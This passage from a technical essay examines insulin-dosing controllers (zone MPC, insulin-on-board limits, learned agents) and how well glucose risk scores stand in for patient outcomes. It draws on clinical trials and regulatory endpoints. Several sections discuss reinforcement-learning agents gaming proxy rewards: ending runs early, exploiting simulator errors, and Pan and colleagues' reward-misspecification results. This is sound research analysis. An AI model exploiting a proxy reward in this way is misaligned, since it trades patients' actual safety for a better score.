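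The quadratic cost is also symmetric. With a target of 110, it penalizes forecasts of 50 and 170 equally. *Gain Scheduling Model* describes a controller with soft upper and lower limits on glucose and a larger penalty for crossing the lower one. This asymmetry changes nothing in the one-dose example, because the forecast never goes below the target. It matters only if the controller accounts for possible error in its forecast.

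Suppose the controller treats glucose falls of 40 and 60 mg/dL per unit of insulin as equally likely, and its cost function has no insulin term. The best dose is 1.73 units under a symmetric cost and 1.56 units if errors below the target count five times as much. Copp, Gondhalekar and Hespanha combine an asymmetric cost with planning for the worst case, so the dose must be acceptable even with unfavorable sensor noise and disturbances. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* describes another approach that forecasts with several models and doses according to the unequal risks of low and high glucose.

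Zone MPC replaces the single glucose target with a range. Doyle and colleagues apply no penalty to glucose between 80 and 140 mg/dL during the day, and outside this zone the penalty grows with the distance from its edge. They justify the zone by the mismatch between model and patient and by the sensor's errors and delays. If a patient is at 115 mg/dL and the sensor reads 125, a controller with a target of 110 adds insulin to correct what is mostly sensor error, while a zone controller stays near the basal rate.

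At night the patent's zone rises to 110–220 mg/dL, with a two-hour transition at each end, and the pump can't exceed 1.5 times the basal rate. The cost function therefore doesn't penalize a glucose level of 219 mg/dL at 3 a.m., even though the inventors acknowledge that 220 mg/dL would be a considerable health risk if it lasted. They accept this because a sleeping patient may not notice low glucose or hear the alarm.

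In tests on 100 virtual patients, a controller that kept the daytime zone all night gave 15% more insulin during the night than one that switched to the night zone, and average glucose was 9% lower. The two controllers did about equally well on a standard grid that grades each patient by highest and lowest glucose, with 86% of patients in the best two categories under both. Unusually, one patient received more insulin over the whole day with the night zone than with the fixed zone, because glucose rose very high overnight and the controller gave a large amount of insulin when the zone moved down between 5 and 7 a.m.

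### Charging for the speed of glucose

A zone makes the controller slow after meals, because glucose can climb quickly for some time before it costs anything. Later versions therefore add a penalty for rising glucose. Lv and colleagues write out a cost of this kind, which in simpler notation is

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{P}\left[l_k^2 + W(v_k)\,h_k^2 + D\,(v_k^+)^2\right] + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left[R_+(u_k^+)^2 + R_-(u_k^-)^2\right]$$

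Here $l_k$ and $h_k$ are the distances below and above the zone, $v_k$ is glucose's rate of change, and $v_k^+$ equals $v_k$ when glucose is rising and zero otherwise. The last two terms separate insulin above the basal rate from insulin below it.

In the standard version that Ozaslan and colleagues started from, the extra penalty on rising glucose applies between 140 and 180 mg/dL. It switches off above 180, where distance from the zone is already heavily penalized. The weight $W$ also depends on how fast glucose is changing and, in their version, on the insulin still active in the body. $W$ is larger when glucose stays high than when glucose is climbing steeply.

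### Limits on insulin on board

Insulin on board is the insulin from earlier doses that has not yet acted. Insulin pumps commonly estimate it so that users don't correct the same high twice. If correcting a high reading takes 1 unit and 0.3 units are still active, the pump suggests 0.7.

An MPC controller can use the same estimate as a hard limit, which no saving in cost can override. Ozaslan and colleagues first calculate how much active insulin the current reading justifies:

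$$IOB_{required} = \frac{G - G_{ref}}{CF}$$

$G_{ref}$ is a reference glucose level and $CF$ is the correction factor, the fall in glucose that one unit produces. The controller may add no more than this amount minus the insulin already on board. At 200 mg/dL, with a reference of 110 and a correction factor of 40, the amount is 2.25 units. If 1.5 units are still active, the limit is 0.75 units on top of the basal dose. Once glucose falls to 150, the amount is only 1 unit, so the controller can give at most the basal dose. The limit would also have cut the 9-unit dose in the short-horizon example to 2.25 units.

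In *Safety constraints in an artificial β-cell*, Ellingsen (2008) tested an MPC controller with and without the limit in simulated patients. The limit reduced time in hypoglycemia from 14.4% to 1.5% without significantly increasing time with high glucose. Ellingsen concedes that the limit makes the controller more conservative than the most effective treatment would be. The best results in the thesis came from a controller that handled meals with the insulin-on-board calculation alone and did no optimization, which raises the question of how much the cost function contributes to good dosing.

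Other groups also found that they needed the insulin-on-board limit. In *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a predictive controller that had done well in simulation on 100 virtual patients, with large meals and errors in both pump and sensor. The patients were at high risk of hypoglycemia until the researchers added an insulin-on-board calculator and an insulin weight that adapts during use. With both additions, the risk was low and time in range was 86.0%. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* compared its own controller with two published ones, including an MPC controller with the speed terms above. Both published controllers relied on an insulin-on-board limit, and the paper concludes that such protection is necessary even when the patient announces meals.

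A fixed limit can be too strict for a patient who has become resistant to insulin, for instance during an illness. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* therefore calculates a range for the insulin on board and tightens or loosens the limit according to how far recent glucose has departed from the model's predictions.

### Tuning the cost until the clinical results look right

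The cost $J$ is a proxy for what matters to patients, just as a training reward is, but engineers keep correcting it. They choose its weights and zones, run the controller, check clinical measures such as time in range, and change the settings if they don't like the results.

Ozaslan and colleagues describe this process unusually openly. They adapted an existing zone controller for pregnancy, which calls for tighter control, with a target range of 63–140 mg/dL. They changed eight settings by trial and error until simulated patients met the clinical targets. They left the insulin weights and horizons alone because they conjectured that changing the other settings would be enough. Some changes affected the cost function, such as lowering the daytime zone from 90–120 to 80–110 mg/dL. Others affected the rules for mealtime doses, which are not part of the cost function.

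The tests used ten virtual adults and 13 scenarios, among them late-pregnancy insulin resistance and badly adjusted prescriptions. Average time in the pregnancy range was 70.6% with the original controller, about 76.5% when only the zones and reference level changed, and 80.8% with all the changes. The tuned controller met the clinical targets in the ten ordinary scenarios but missed at least one of them in each of the three extreme ones. Average time below 63 mg/dL rose from about 0.5% to 0.8%. (The abstract gives 3.5% for the tuned controller, which doesn't match the paper's own table.)

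The paper also shows why tuning shouldn't maximize time in range alone. In a scenario where the prescription had not been adjusted for pregnancy, a zone of 70–90 mg/dL gave 90.5% time in range, compared with 87.1% for the chosen zone of 80–110. The researchers still kept the lower edge at 80 because holding glucose below that level may restrict fetal growth. Time in range does not measure this harm, so an automatic search would not have accounted for it unless someone had added it to the objective.

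Tuning and testing a controller on the same ten virtual patients tends to overstate its performance. A pilot study in real patients is therefore better evidence, though it had only eight participants. They used the controller for 48 hours, with no restrictions on meals or activity, and spent 79.3% of the time in the pregnancy glucose range and 1.6% below it.

*Safety and Performance of the Omnipod Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a larger study, tested the personalized MPC algorithm of the Omnipod, a commercial insulin pump, in 36 adults, adolescents and children for 96 hours under supervision. Depending on age group, they spent an average of 1.9 to 2.5% of the time below 70 mg/dL and 3.5 to 8.6% at or above 250. Compared with the preceding week of usual treatment, adolescents and children spent significantly less time at or above 250, and adults spent significantly less time below 70. These results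 are good, but they reflect the whole system, including supervision and the users' own mealtime doses, so they can't show that any particular weight in the cost function is right.

Part of the tuning can be based on data. *Pulsatile Zone MPC with asymmetric stationary cost for artificial pancreas* (2024) uses regression models for carbohydrate counting and glucose rate of change to help set its insulin-on-board limit. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review, describes controllers that use statistics to detect unannounced meals. They fit a curve to recent readings, estimate the probability of a disturbance, and give an early dose scaled to that probability and to the patient's daily insulin. Both methods use data to set parts of the controller outside the cost function, but neither uses it to set the relative weight of high and low glucose.

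### MPC compared with learned controllers

Published comparisons between MPC and learned controllers depend heavily on the MPC's tuning. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) tested a learned controller called TSODE on virtual adults for 14 days. Average time in range was 83.75% with TSODE and 75.89% with a baseline that combined MPC with learned dose selection. Time below 70 mg/dL was 8.8% with TSODE and 23.1% with the baseline.

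A controller that leaves patients hypoglycemic for almost a quarter of the time is a weak baseline. With the standard zone controller in the pregnancy study, time in hypoglycemia never exceeded 5.6%, even in the scenario designed to cause lows, although the patients ate smaller meals. TSODE's own figure of 8.8% is more than twice the recommended maximum of 4%. Much of TSODE's safety also comes from MPC techniques. It forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, reduces or rejects doses that look dangerous, and caps insulin on board.

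An MPC controller has fewer ways than a learning agent to exploit a badly written score. Its cost always covers the same number of steps, so it can't gain by ending a run early, as an agent trained on plain negative risk can. It optimizes against its own small model and isn't trained on the simulator, so it can't learn to exploit the simulator's errors. An engineer can still exploit them accidentally by keeping the settings that work best on the virtual patients. The controller's hard limits also apply regardless of the cost function.

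A misprint shows how much the limits matter. The reward that Lv and colleagues print for their learning agent is about −99 at 54 mg/dL but 0 just below it. Two coefficients are almost certainly 100 times too large, since dividing them by 100 makes the pieces of the formula join up. An agent trained on the printed version would get more reward for lowering a patient's glucose from 60 mg/dL to 50. If an MPC controller's cost function contained the same mistake, the insulin-on-board limit above would stop the controller from giving more than the basal dose at 60 mg/dL, but the controller might still fail to switch the pump off, as the patient would need.

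Lv and colleagues combine the two kinds of controller. They train a set of related policies and measure how much the policies disagree. The final dose is a weighted average of the learned dose and the MPC dose, with more weight on the one with the smaller variance. Suppose MPC proposes 1 unit with a variance of 1, and the learned policies propose 3 units on average. If the learned policies' variance is also 1, the patient gets 2 units. If they disagree more and their variance is 9, the patient gets 1.2 units.

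In simulation, the combination achieved more time in range and fewer lows than either zone MPC or a learned policy alone. It protects patients in situations that were rare in training, where the policies are likely to recommend different doses. It offers much less protection against a wrong reward, because all the policies train on the same reward and may well recommend the same bad dose. The average would then move toward that dose.

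## Checking glucose scores against patient outcomes

When an experimenter uses a glucose risk score as the true reward, the score still stands in for outcomes that people with type 1 diabetes care about, such as keeping their sight, avoiding passing out and living a long time. A simulator computes none of these outcomes because it models patients' glucose levels but not their eyes or kidneys. Medical researchers use the term surrogate endpoint for a measurement that replaces an outcome patients experience, and they have spent decades testing which surrogates are reliable.

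Scores for high glucose are linked to patient outcomes through several steps. The risk of each reading contributes to time in range over some weeks, time in range correlates with HbA1c, and HbA1c predicts damage over years. Low glucose is linked to outcomes more directly, because a low reading can lead within minutes to severe hypoglycemia, in which the person needs someone else's help, and occasionally to death. The evidence is strongest for the link between HbA1c and damage to small blood vessels, and much weaker for links between outcomes and the momentary scores that agents train on.

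### The trial behind HbA1c

The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) compared intensive with standard treatment in 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes, following them for an average of 6.5 years between 1983 and 1993, according to *Vascular memory*. The intensive group took at least three insulin injections a day or used a pump, while the standard group took one or two injections a day. *Practical steps to improving the management of type 1 diabetes* gives the average HbA1c as 7.1% in the intensive group and 9.1% in the standard group.

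Intensive treatment reduced new cases of retinopathy (damage to the retina) by 76% and the worsening of existing cases by 54%. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about diabetic retinopathy* reports absolute rates pooled from two trials with 768 participants. Retinopathy developed in 6.2% of people under strict control and 23.2% under standard treatment, so strict control prevented retinopathy in about 17 of every 100 people.

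The difference in HbA1c accounted for more than 90% of intensive treatment's benefit to the eyes. That share matters more than the size of the benefit when judging HbA1c as a surrogate. If intensive treatment had protected eyes mainly in some other way, such as through more frequent clinic visits, lowering HbA1c by a different method might not have protected them.

Intensive treatment also caused severe hypoglycemia more often. In the trial's 1993 report, the intensive group had 62 episodes needing another person's help per 100 patient-years, against 19 in the standard group. Over 6.5 years, the difference comes to about 280 extra episodes per 100 patients, or roughly 16 for each of the 17 people spared retinopathy. This ratio should not be used directly in a reward, because it ignores the kidney and nerve damage that the treatment also prevented and comes from an era without CGMs or modern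 insulins. But it relates one actual harm to another, which neither Kovatchev's nor Magni's constants do.

After the trial, researchers kept following its participants in a study called EDIC. By EDIC's eleventh year, the two groups' HbA1c differed by only 0.1 percentage points, but the people who had received intensive treatment still had fewer complications, and 42% fewer cardiovascular events. In 2015 the researchers reported 43 deaths among the 711 people in the intensive group and 64 among the 730 in the standard group, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

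This lasting effect is a problem for any reward that adds up risk step by step. Apart from discounting, such a reward gives an hour at 250 mg/dL the same penalty whatever the patient's history, but the follow-up suggests that years of good or bad control keep affecting the body long after glucose has changed. A ten-day simulation can't capture that, even with a different risk index.

### Two patients with the same HbA1c

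HbA1c tracks average glucose because it measures the share of hemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose attached. The standard conversion is

$$\text{average glucose (mg/dL)} = 28.7 \times \text{HbA1c (\%)} - 46.7$$

An HbA1c of 7% corresponds to an average glucose of 154 mg/dL. One patient could reach that average by staying at 154, and another by spending half the time at 54 and half at 254.

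| Glucose record | HbA1c from average (%) | Time in range (%) | Average Kovatchev risk | Average Magni risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 154 mg/dL | 7.0 | 100 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Half at 54, half at 254 | 7.0 | 0 | 20.9 | 29.7 |

The second patient is in danger every day, but HbA1c doesn't show it. The risk indices capture this danger better because they score each reading before averaging, even though HbA1c is the best-validated surrogate. This doesn't mean they predict eye damage better. In the DCCT, lower HbA1c was associated with healthier eyes but also with more episodes of severe hypoglycemia, so someone judging the treatment by HbA1c alone would have missed its main harm.

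The same conversion gives an HbA1c of about 5.5% for 112.5 mg/dL, the level with the best score on Kovatchev's index, and about 6.5% for 139 mg/dL, the level with the best score on Magni's. Both are below the average HbA1c in the DCCT's intensive group, so the trial can't show which is the better target for a patient. They differ by nearly a full percentage point, almost half the difference between the trial's two groups.

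HbA1c can also mislead about an individual's average glucose. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the International Society for Pediatric and Adolescent Diabetes raised this objection in comments on the FDA's proposed trial endpoints. It said that people with the same HbA1c can have quite different average glucose, and that the test is unreliable in people with kidney failure or conditions that affect red blood cells. A simulator avoids these problems because it doesn't model red blood cells, but an HbA1c calculated from simulated glucose is only the average in other units and adds no evidence.

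### ACCORD and the limits of a lower target

A lower HbA1c may not always mean a healthier patient, so a reward that pushes it down as far as possible without causing low blood glucose may be the wrong one. A large trial called ACCORD (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) is usually cited as the warning. It studied type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes insulin but responds poorly to it, so its results don't transfer directly to type 1.

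ACCORD enrolled 10,251 people with an average age of 62 who had heart disease or a high risk of it. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6% in the intensive treatment group and between 7.0 and 7.9% in the other, and the groups reached about 6.4% and 7.5%. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment in 2008, after an average of 3.5 years, because the death rate was 22% higher in that group, with 257 deaths compared with 203 in the other.

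Low glucose seemed the most likely explanation for the higher death rate under intensive treatment, since severe episodes were about three times as common as under standard treatment. People who had a severe low were more likely to die in both groups, but among them, the death rate was no higher in the intensive group than in the standard group. Unrecorded lows could still have contributed.

In another analysis by the investigators, the extra deaths occurred mainly among people in the intensive group whose HbA1c stayed above 7% despite the treatment. This makes it harder to believe that the deaths came simply from pushing glucose too low. Perhaps these patients were sicker in ways the trial didn't measure, or perhaps the growing number of drugs harmed them. Intensive treatment also caused more weight gain. The trial wasn't designed to separate these explanations, and none has won general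 acceptance.

How a patient reaches a glucose level matters when choosing a reward. In ACCORD, patients given intensive treatment had lower HbA1c, a respected surrogate outcome, but died more often than those given standard treatment. A steady 112.5 mg/dL, the ideal under Kovatchev risk, implies a lower HbA1c than ACCORD's intensive target. A closed-loop controller might hold a person with type 1 diabetes there safely, but the ACCORD result is a reason to want evidence of that.

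### Time in range

Battelino, Danne and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation*, published the international consensus on how much time people should spend at each glucose level. *Time in range*, a review, lists the main targets, and the *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* adds one for very high readings. Most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes should meet all of these:

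| Glucose (mg/dL) | Target share of time | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 70–180 | over 70% | over 16.8 hours |
| Below 70 | under 4% | under 58 minutes |
| Below 54 | under 1% | under 14 minutes |
| Above 180 | under 25% | under 6 hours |
| Above 250 | under 5% | under 72 minutes |

For frail patients, the consensus lowers the time-in-range target to 50% and allows up to 10% of the time above 250 mg/dL, but cuts the limit on time below 70 mg/dL from 4% to 1%. Lows are more dangerous for these patients, and some won't live long enough to suffer the slow damage that highs cause. A risk index with fixed constants weights highs and lows the same way for every patient.

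The separate limits are necessary because time in range doesn't measure how far a reading lies outside the range. Suppose two patients each spend 76% of the time at 130 mg/dL. The first spends the other 24% at 190 and the second spends it at 350. Both meet the targets for time in range and time above 180, but their averages are 144 and 183 mg/dL, which correspond to an HbA1c of about 6.7% and 8.0%. Of the targets in the table, the second patient misses only the limit on time above 250.

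On average, HbA1c falls as time in range rises. *Increased Derived Time in Range Is Associated with Reduced Risk*, an analysis of a trial in type 2 diabetes, links 70% time in range to an HbA1c of about 7%, and 50% to about 8%. These figures are population averages, and the two invented patients show how far individuals can differ from them.

No trial like the DCCT has tested time in range, because CGMs weren't available when the DCCT began. Kovatchev and co-workers therefore added computed 14-day CGM traces to the DCCT's data. HealthDay's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Can Predict Microvascular Complications in Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) reports that time in range from these virtual traces predicted retinopathy and nerve damage about as well as HbA1c did. The result is encouraging, but the traces had to come from the trial's records, which included HbA1c, so part of the agreement may be due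 to how the traces were computed.

Studies with real sensors avoid that problem but have others. *CGM‐derived average glucose is more strongly associated with microvascular complications than HbA1c* compared 1,404 people with type 1 diabetes. Those with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced form in which fragile new blood vessels grow, had a typical time in range of 43%, compared with 52% for those without it. Time below 70 mg/dL was 2% in both groups, as expected if high glucose causes the damage. However, time in range varied much more within each group than the nine-point gap between them. Retinopathy also takes years to develop, so recent sensor data may not resemble the glucose levels that caused it.

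*Can continuous glucose monitoring-derived glycemic variability predict retinal neurodegeneration earlier than HbA1c* cites a study of 808 people with type 1 diabetes in which more time in range was associated with fewer eye, kidney and nerve complications. Some associations remained after the researchers adjusted for HbA1c, which suggests that time in range provides information that HbA1c does not. That study also looked at a single point in time. In a passage about type 2 diabetes research, the *Consensus statement* cautions that not all studies have found the same link.

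Time in range is therefore a plausible surrogate for eye damage in type 1 diabetes, though the evidence for it is weaker than for HbA1c. The evidence for the Kovatchev and Magni risk indices is more indirect. Studies of the LBGI, the low-glucose half of Kovatchev's index, found that it helps predict significant lows, but no trial has shown that lowering the total of either index reduces complications.

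### Endpoints that regulators accept

Drug regulators are stricter than machine-learning researchers about which measurements count as proof of benefit. In its draft guidance *Diabetes Mellitus* (2023), the FDA accepts a reduction in HbA1c as a validated surrogate for a lower risk of small-vessel disease, and cites the DCCT as the evidence for type 1. A company can win approval by showing that its drug lowers HbA1c, without later proving that the drug prevents blindness.

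The FDA does not accept time in range as the main endpoint for a claim of better glucose control, because researchers haven't established it as a surrogate for a clinical outcome. If a drug has already shown a benefit on HbA1c or hypoglycemia, its label may describe its time-in-range results.

The FDA treats severe hypoglycemia as a clinical endpoint because it directly measures how a person feels, functions or survives. Glucose readings below 54 mg/dL are an accepted surrogate for harms such as confusion and poor coordination. Because severe episodes are rare, a trial may combine them with these low readings in one endpoint, but it should still record enough severe episodes to check that both change in the same direction.

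One of the draft's conditions would be a useful test for learned controllers. A company that claims fewer lows must show that average control stayed about the same, because higher average glucose tends to mean fewer lows. The estimated HbA1c difference should be no more than 0.1 percentage points, or about 3 mg/dL of average glucose. An agent that avoids lows by letting average glucose rise by 10 mg/dL would raise HbA1c by about 0.35 points and fail. Reporting average glucose next to time below range lets readers apply this test to a simulated result.

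The draft is still not final; the FDA's technical document *Submitting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data in Clinical Trials* (May 2026) refers to it as a draft. The newer document describes how companies should format CGM data but doesn't give standard definitions of CGM endpoints, so each company must define and justify its own. In UVA Health's *Continuous glucose monitor data predicts type 1 diabetes complications*, Kovatchev says CGM is not accepted as a primary outcome in drug trials because large, long-term CGM studies are lacking.

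*Weekly Insulin Efsitora Alfa (Onswik) Gains FDA approval for Type 2 Diabetes* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the FDA approved a once-weekly insulin in September 2026 after four trials showed that its effect on HbA1c was at most 0.4 percentage points worse than daily insulin's.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes a similar position in its *Guideline on clinical investigation of medicinal products in the treatment or prevention* (2023), in force since January 2024. HbA1c is the primary endpoint and time in range is a secondary one. If a trial of an add-on drug for type 1 diabetes aims only to show that HbA1c is no worse than with placebo, hypoglycemia becomes a second primary endpoint. The EMA gives time in range slightly more weight than the FDA does. A company can't claim that a new insulin is superior just because it reduces glucose swings after meals, but it can support the claim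 by showing that time in range also improves.

Neither agency accepts a lower insulin dose by itself as a benefit. The EMA adds that cutting the dose in people who lack insulin could raise the risk of ketoacidosis. This matters for experiments that use treatment cost as the true reward, because that cost falls with the dose.

These rules cover drugs, but a dosing algorithm is part of a device. The EMA's guideline excludes insulin delivery systems, and the FDA's 2026 document excludes closed-loop systems. The FDA's view of time in range as a drug endpoint does not bind developers of dosing algorithms, but the scientific objection behind that view also applies to their results.

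Regulators sometimes accept new surrogates. In *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, Kowalski (2026) told a US House subcommittee in July 2026 that the FDA had recently approved Tzield, a drug that slows type 1 diabetes, for people already diagnosed. The decision relied on C-peptide, a blood marker of how much insulin the body still makes. Kowalski, who heads the charity Breakthrough T1D, said the FDA had resisted using this marker for decades despite broad scientific agreement on its value.

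### What glucose scores leave out

Two controllers can produce identical glucose levels, and so get the same result on every score discussed so far, but affect patients' lives very differently. One might run unattended, while the other requires a carbohydrate count at every meal and sounds an alarm at 3 a.m.

Kowalski, who has type 1 diabetes, says managing it takes constant attention to insulin, glucose, food and exercise. The disease is also expensive. Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, spends an estimated $33,787 a year on each member with type 1 diabetes, more than twice what it spends on the average member.

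Fear of low glucose affects patients' glucose as well as their mood. The FDA's draft guidance calls it a significant barrier to reaching glucose goals, since someone who dreads passing out may deliberately keep their glucose high. The virtual patients in simglucose feel no fear and never override the controller. A policy with an excellent average but a few frightening drops could do worse in real use than in simulation because its users would stop trusting it.

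The EMA recommends that trials use questionnaires about treatment burden, satisfaction and daily life, partly to put CGM results in context. A virtual patient can't fill one in, but an experimenter can easily count some of the causes of burden, such as night-time readings low enough to trigger an alarm, or the number of times the user has to give the controller information. The experimenter would still have to ask patients how many minutes in range an undisturbed night is worth to them. Breakthrough T1D is now analyzing data on how people with type 1 diabetes weigh the risks and benefits of new treatments.

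### PAINT and simulated preferences

Emerson and colleagues built PAINT, a method that lets patients shape a controller's reward. The patient draws a line beneath a past glucose record, high where things went as desired and low where they didn't. A neural network learns to predict the height of the line, from −1 to +1, and then labels the rest of the patient's data. The controller first trains on Magni risk alone, then retrains on the patient's labels with a penalty for departing from the doses the first version would give. A slider sets the weight of the patient's preferences relative to that penalty.

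The test used three virtual patients and no real ones. The researchers wrote mathematical functions to stand in for patients' drawings. These functions rewarded things like keeping glucose in range or giving more insulin at certain times, but none covered effort, sleep, fear or money. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can follow stated preferences, but gives no evidence about what patients prefer.

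Time in range and Magni risk, two respected glucose scores, can rank the same agents differently. In one comparison, three ways of labeling the data all aimed to raise time in range. The most successful raised it by 6.4%, but its total Magni reward was −24,180, about 17% worse than the −20,680 of an agent with no glucose target. A simpler labeling raised time in range by only 3.8% but scored −17,560, about 15% better than that agent. An experimenter would therefore choose the first labeling if they treated time in range as the true reward, and the simpler one if they used Magni risk instead.

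The conflict is even larger for the PID controller in the same study. The researchers searched for the glucose target that gave the most time in range while keeping Magni risk within a limit. The setting they chose scored −34,489, which matches the controller's score at a target of 100 mg/dL. The target with the best Magni risk was much higher, at 160 mg/dL.

In another test, the labels rewarded extra insulin in the two hours before regular meals, but the retrained agent gave more insulin after meals instead. Its glucose score still improved, with time in range after meals rising from 33.2% to 44.2%. The researchers suggest that dosing before meals varied too little in the training data for the agent to learn the rewarded behavior.

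PAINT also kept working when the researchers reversed 80% of the labels. That is reassuring if a patient makes mistakes, and the researchers present it as a safety feature. It also suggests that the original training on Magni risk still strongly influences the agent's doses. A patient who disagreed with how Magni risk weighs high glucose against low glucose might draw a careful line and see little change in the doses.

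## Training on glucose risk and scoring on treatment cost

Pan and colleagues trained networks on glycemic risk and scored them on the patient's expected treatment cost. Larger networks led to higher costs, which they counted as misalignment. Whether that label is fair depends heavily on how the cost is calculated and on the price of insulin, which has fallen steeply in the United States since they ran the experiment.

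### The experiment

On the dosing task that Fox and colleagues had designed, Pan and colleagues trained an agent with soft actor-critic, an algorithm suited to actions that can take any value in a range. It trains two kinds of neural network together. The actor chooses a dose $a$ after an observation $s$, and the critic estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ that will follow. Training moves the critic's estimate toward

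$$r + \gamma\,[\,Q(s',a') - \alpha \ln \pi(a'|s')\,]$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward just received, $s'$ is the next observation, $a'$ is the dose the actor picks there, and $\pi(a'|s')$ is how likely the actor was to pick it. The term with $\alpha$ is a bonus for unpredictability, which keeps the agent trying other doses instead of settling early on one. The actor then shifts toward the doses with the highest estimates.

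Agents with larger networks reduced hypoglycemic risk further, but they also gave more insulin, and the patient's expected cost went up.

The agent used more insulin with less risk of lows, although extra insulin usually causes them. Timing could explain this, since an agent that doses early in a meal and holds back three hours later can use more insulin in total and still cause fewer lows. Some of the extra insulin may also have gone to treating high glucose, which improves the proxy too. If lows became rarer, the expected cost of emergency visits fell, and the whole increase in cost came from insulin.

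### The cost formula

The simulator has no emergency rooms, so the experimenter needs a rule that turns glucose readings into an expected number of visits. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who reuse the environment, print one in a cost reward that they credit to Pan and colleagues. For a reading $b_t$ and a dose $u_t$, the reward is

$$r_{cost} = -0.32\,u_t - \mathbb{1}[b_t<70]\;\frac{10\times 1350}{12\times 24\times 365}$$

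The symbol $\mathbb{1}[b_t<70]$ equals 1 when the reading is below 70 mg/dL and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of five-minute steps in a year, 105,120. A patient who spent all year below 70 would therefore pay for ten emergency visits, or $13,500, which comes to about 13 cents per low reading. An hour below 70 costs $1.54, as much as 4.8 units of insulin.

A patient who is below 70 for 4% of the time, the recommended maximum, would average 0.4 visits a year under this rule. That seems a reasonable order of magnitude, since the intensive group in the DCCT had 0.62 severe episodes per person per year, and presumably not all of them led to a hospital visit. But the rule is also crude, because it assigns the same cost to a reading of 69 as to a reading of 30.

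Insulin makes up most of the total cost for the average virtual adult, who uses 47 units a day. At 32 cents a unit, that comes to $15.04, while having low blood glucose 4% of the time adds only $1.48. The true reward for such a patient therefore mostly penalizes insulin use. The paper doesn't name its virtual patient, and the balance would be different for a small child, who needs much less insulin.

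The formula assigns no cost to high glucose. A policy that gives no insulin causes no lows, so it gets the best possible score, a cost of zero, as long as glucose stays below the level at which the simulator ends the run. A real person with type 1 diabetes would develop ketoacidosis without insulin, but the simulator doesn't model the acids that cause it.

Ending the run carries a penalty of $10^{13}$, or ten trillion dollars per death in the formula's units. This certainly removes the incentive to end runs early, but it makes average cost useless for any policy that ever kills the patient, because a single death in a million runs would raise the average by $10 million.

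The risk reward that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print beside the cost reward contains a surprise, because it also penalizes insulin:

$$r_{risk} = -10\,\big(3.5506\,[(\ln b_t)^{0.8353} - 3.7932]\big)^2 - 10\,u_t$$

Pan and colleagues describe their proxy as glycemic risk, so the insulin term may be a later addition. At 47 units a day, it subtracts 470 points a day from the reward. At the median risk that Fox and colleagues reported for their best agent, the glucose penalty would be about 1,370 points a day, after adjusting for the different multiplier, so the insulin term would be about a quarter of the total penalty. But one unit of insulin subtracts only 10 points, and a single reading at 250 mg/dL subtracts 17.6, so the agent still has a strong incentive to dose. If this was the proxy in 2022, the larger networks used more insulin even though the reward included a penalty for it.

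### Misalignment without a phase transition

Pan and colleagues use "phase transition", a term from physics, for a capability threshold at which an agent's behavior changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. They tested nine proxies across their four environments and found misalignment with five. Four of those five also showed a phase transition, including the traffic proxy that led larger networks to park the merging cars on the ramp. With the fifth, the glucose proxy, the true reward got worse as the networks grew, but they saw no sudden change in the agent's behavior.

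The difference between a gradual and a sudden loss of true reward matters mainly for early warning. If the true reward holds steady up to some network size and then collapses, tests on smaller agents won't show that the collapse is coming. In the glucose environment, someone who plotted treatment cost against network size could have seen the cost rising and stopped using larger networks. This helps only if someone is measuring the true reward, and a gradual loss can end up as large as a sudden one.

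The difference probably comes from the task. Parking a car on a ramp instead of merging is a distinct maneuver that an agent either finds or doesn't, while giving 48 units of insulin a day instead of 47 is a slight increase in the same treatment. The proxy, Magni risk, also limits the excess because it heavily penalizes the low blood glucose that adding more insulin eventually causes.

Ending the run early is the only exploit in this environment that could produce a sharp break, and the termination penalty outweighs the reward gained by doing so. The smooth result for this reward and this range of network sizes therefore does not rule out phase transitions in insulin dosing generally.

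### The price at which the result reverses

At the paper's prices, one emergency visit costs as much as 4,219 units of insulin, about 90 days' supply for the average virtual adult. Extra insulin therefore saves money only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. If the agent gives this adult 10% more insulin, the increase must prevent one visit about every two and a half years to cover its cost.

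At 32 cents a unit, a standard vial of 1,000 units costs $320, but American list prices have since dropped. In 2023, Eli Lilly cut the price of its unbranded rapid-acting insulin, lispro, to $25 a vial (2.5 cents a unit), and in January 2024 Novo Nordisk cut the price of its brand NovoLog to about $72 (about 7.2 cents a unit). If a visit still costs $1,350, it is now equivalent to 54,000 units of Lilly's lispro or about 18,750 units of NovoLog. Hospital prices have probably risen, which would raise these figures.

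The change is large enough to reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy gives an adult 40 units a day and leaves glucose below 70 mg/dL for 4% of the time, while another gives 47 units and leaves it there for 1%. The printed formula gives these daily costs:

| Insulin price per unit | 40 units a day, 4% of time below 70 | 47 units a day, 1% of time below 70 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.32 | $14.28 | $15.41 |
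| $0.072 | $4.36 | $3.75 |
| $0.025 | $2.48 | $1.54 |

At 32 cents a unit, raising the insulin dose from 40 units to 47 looks like reward hacking, because the patient has fewer episodes of low blood sugar but a higher treatment cost. Below about 16 cents a unit, which includes both of the newer prices, the same change improves both rewards.

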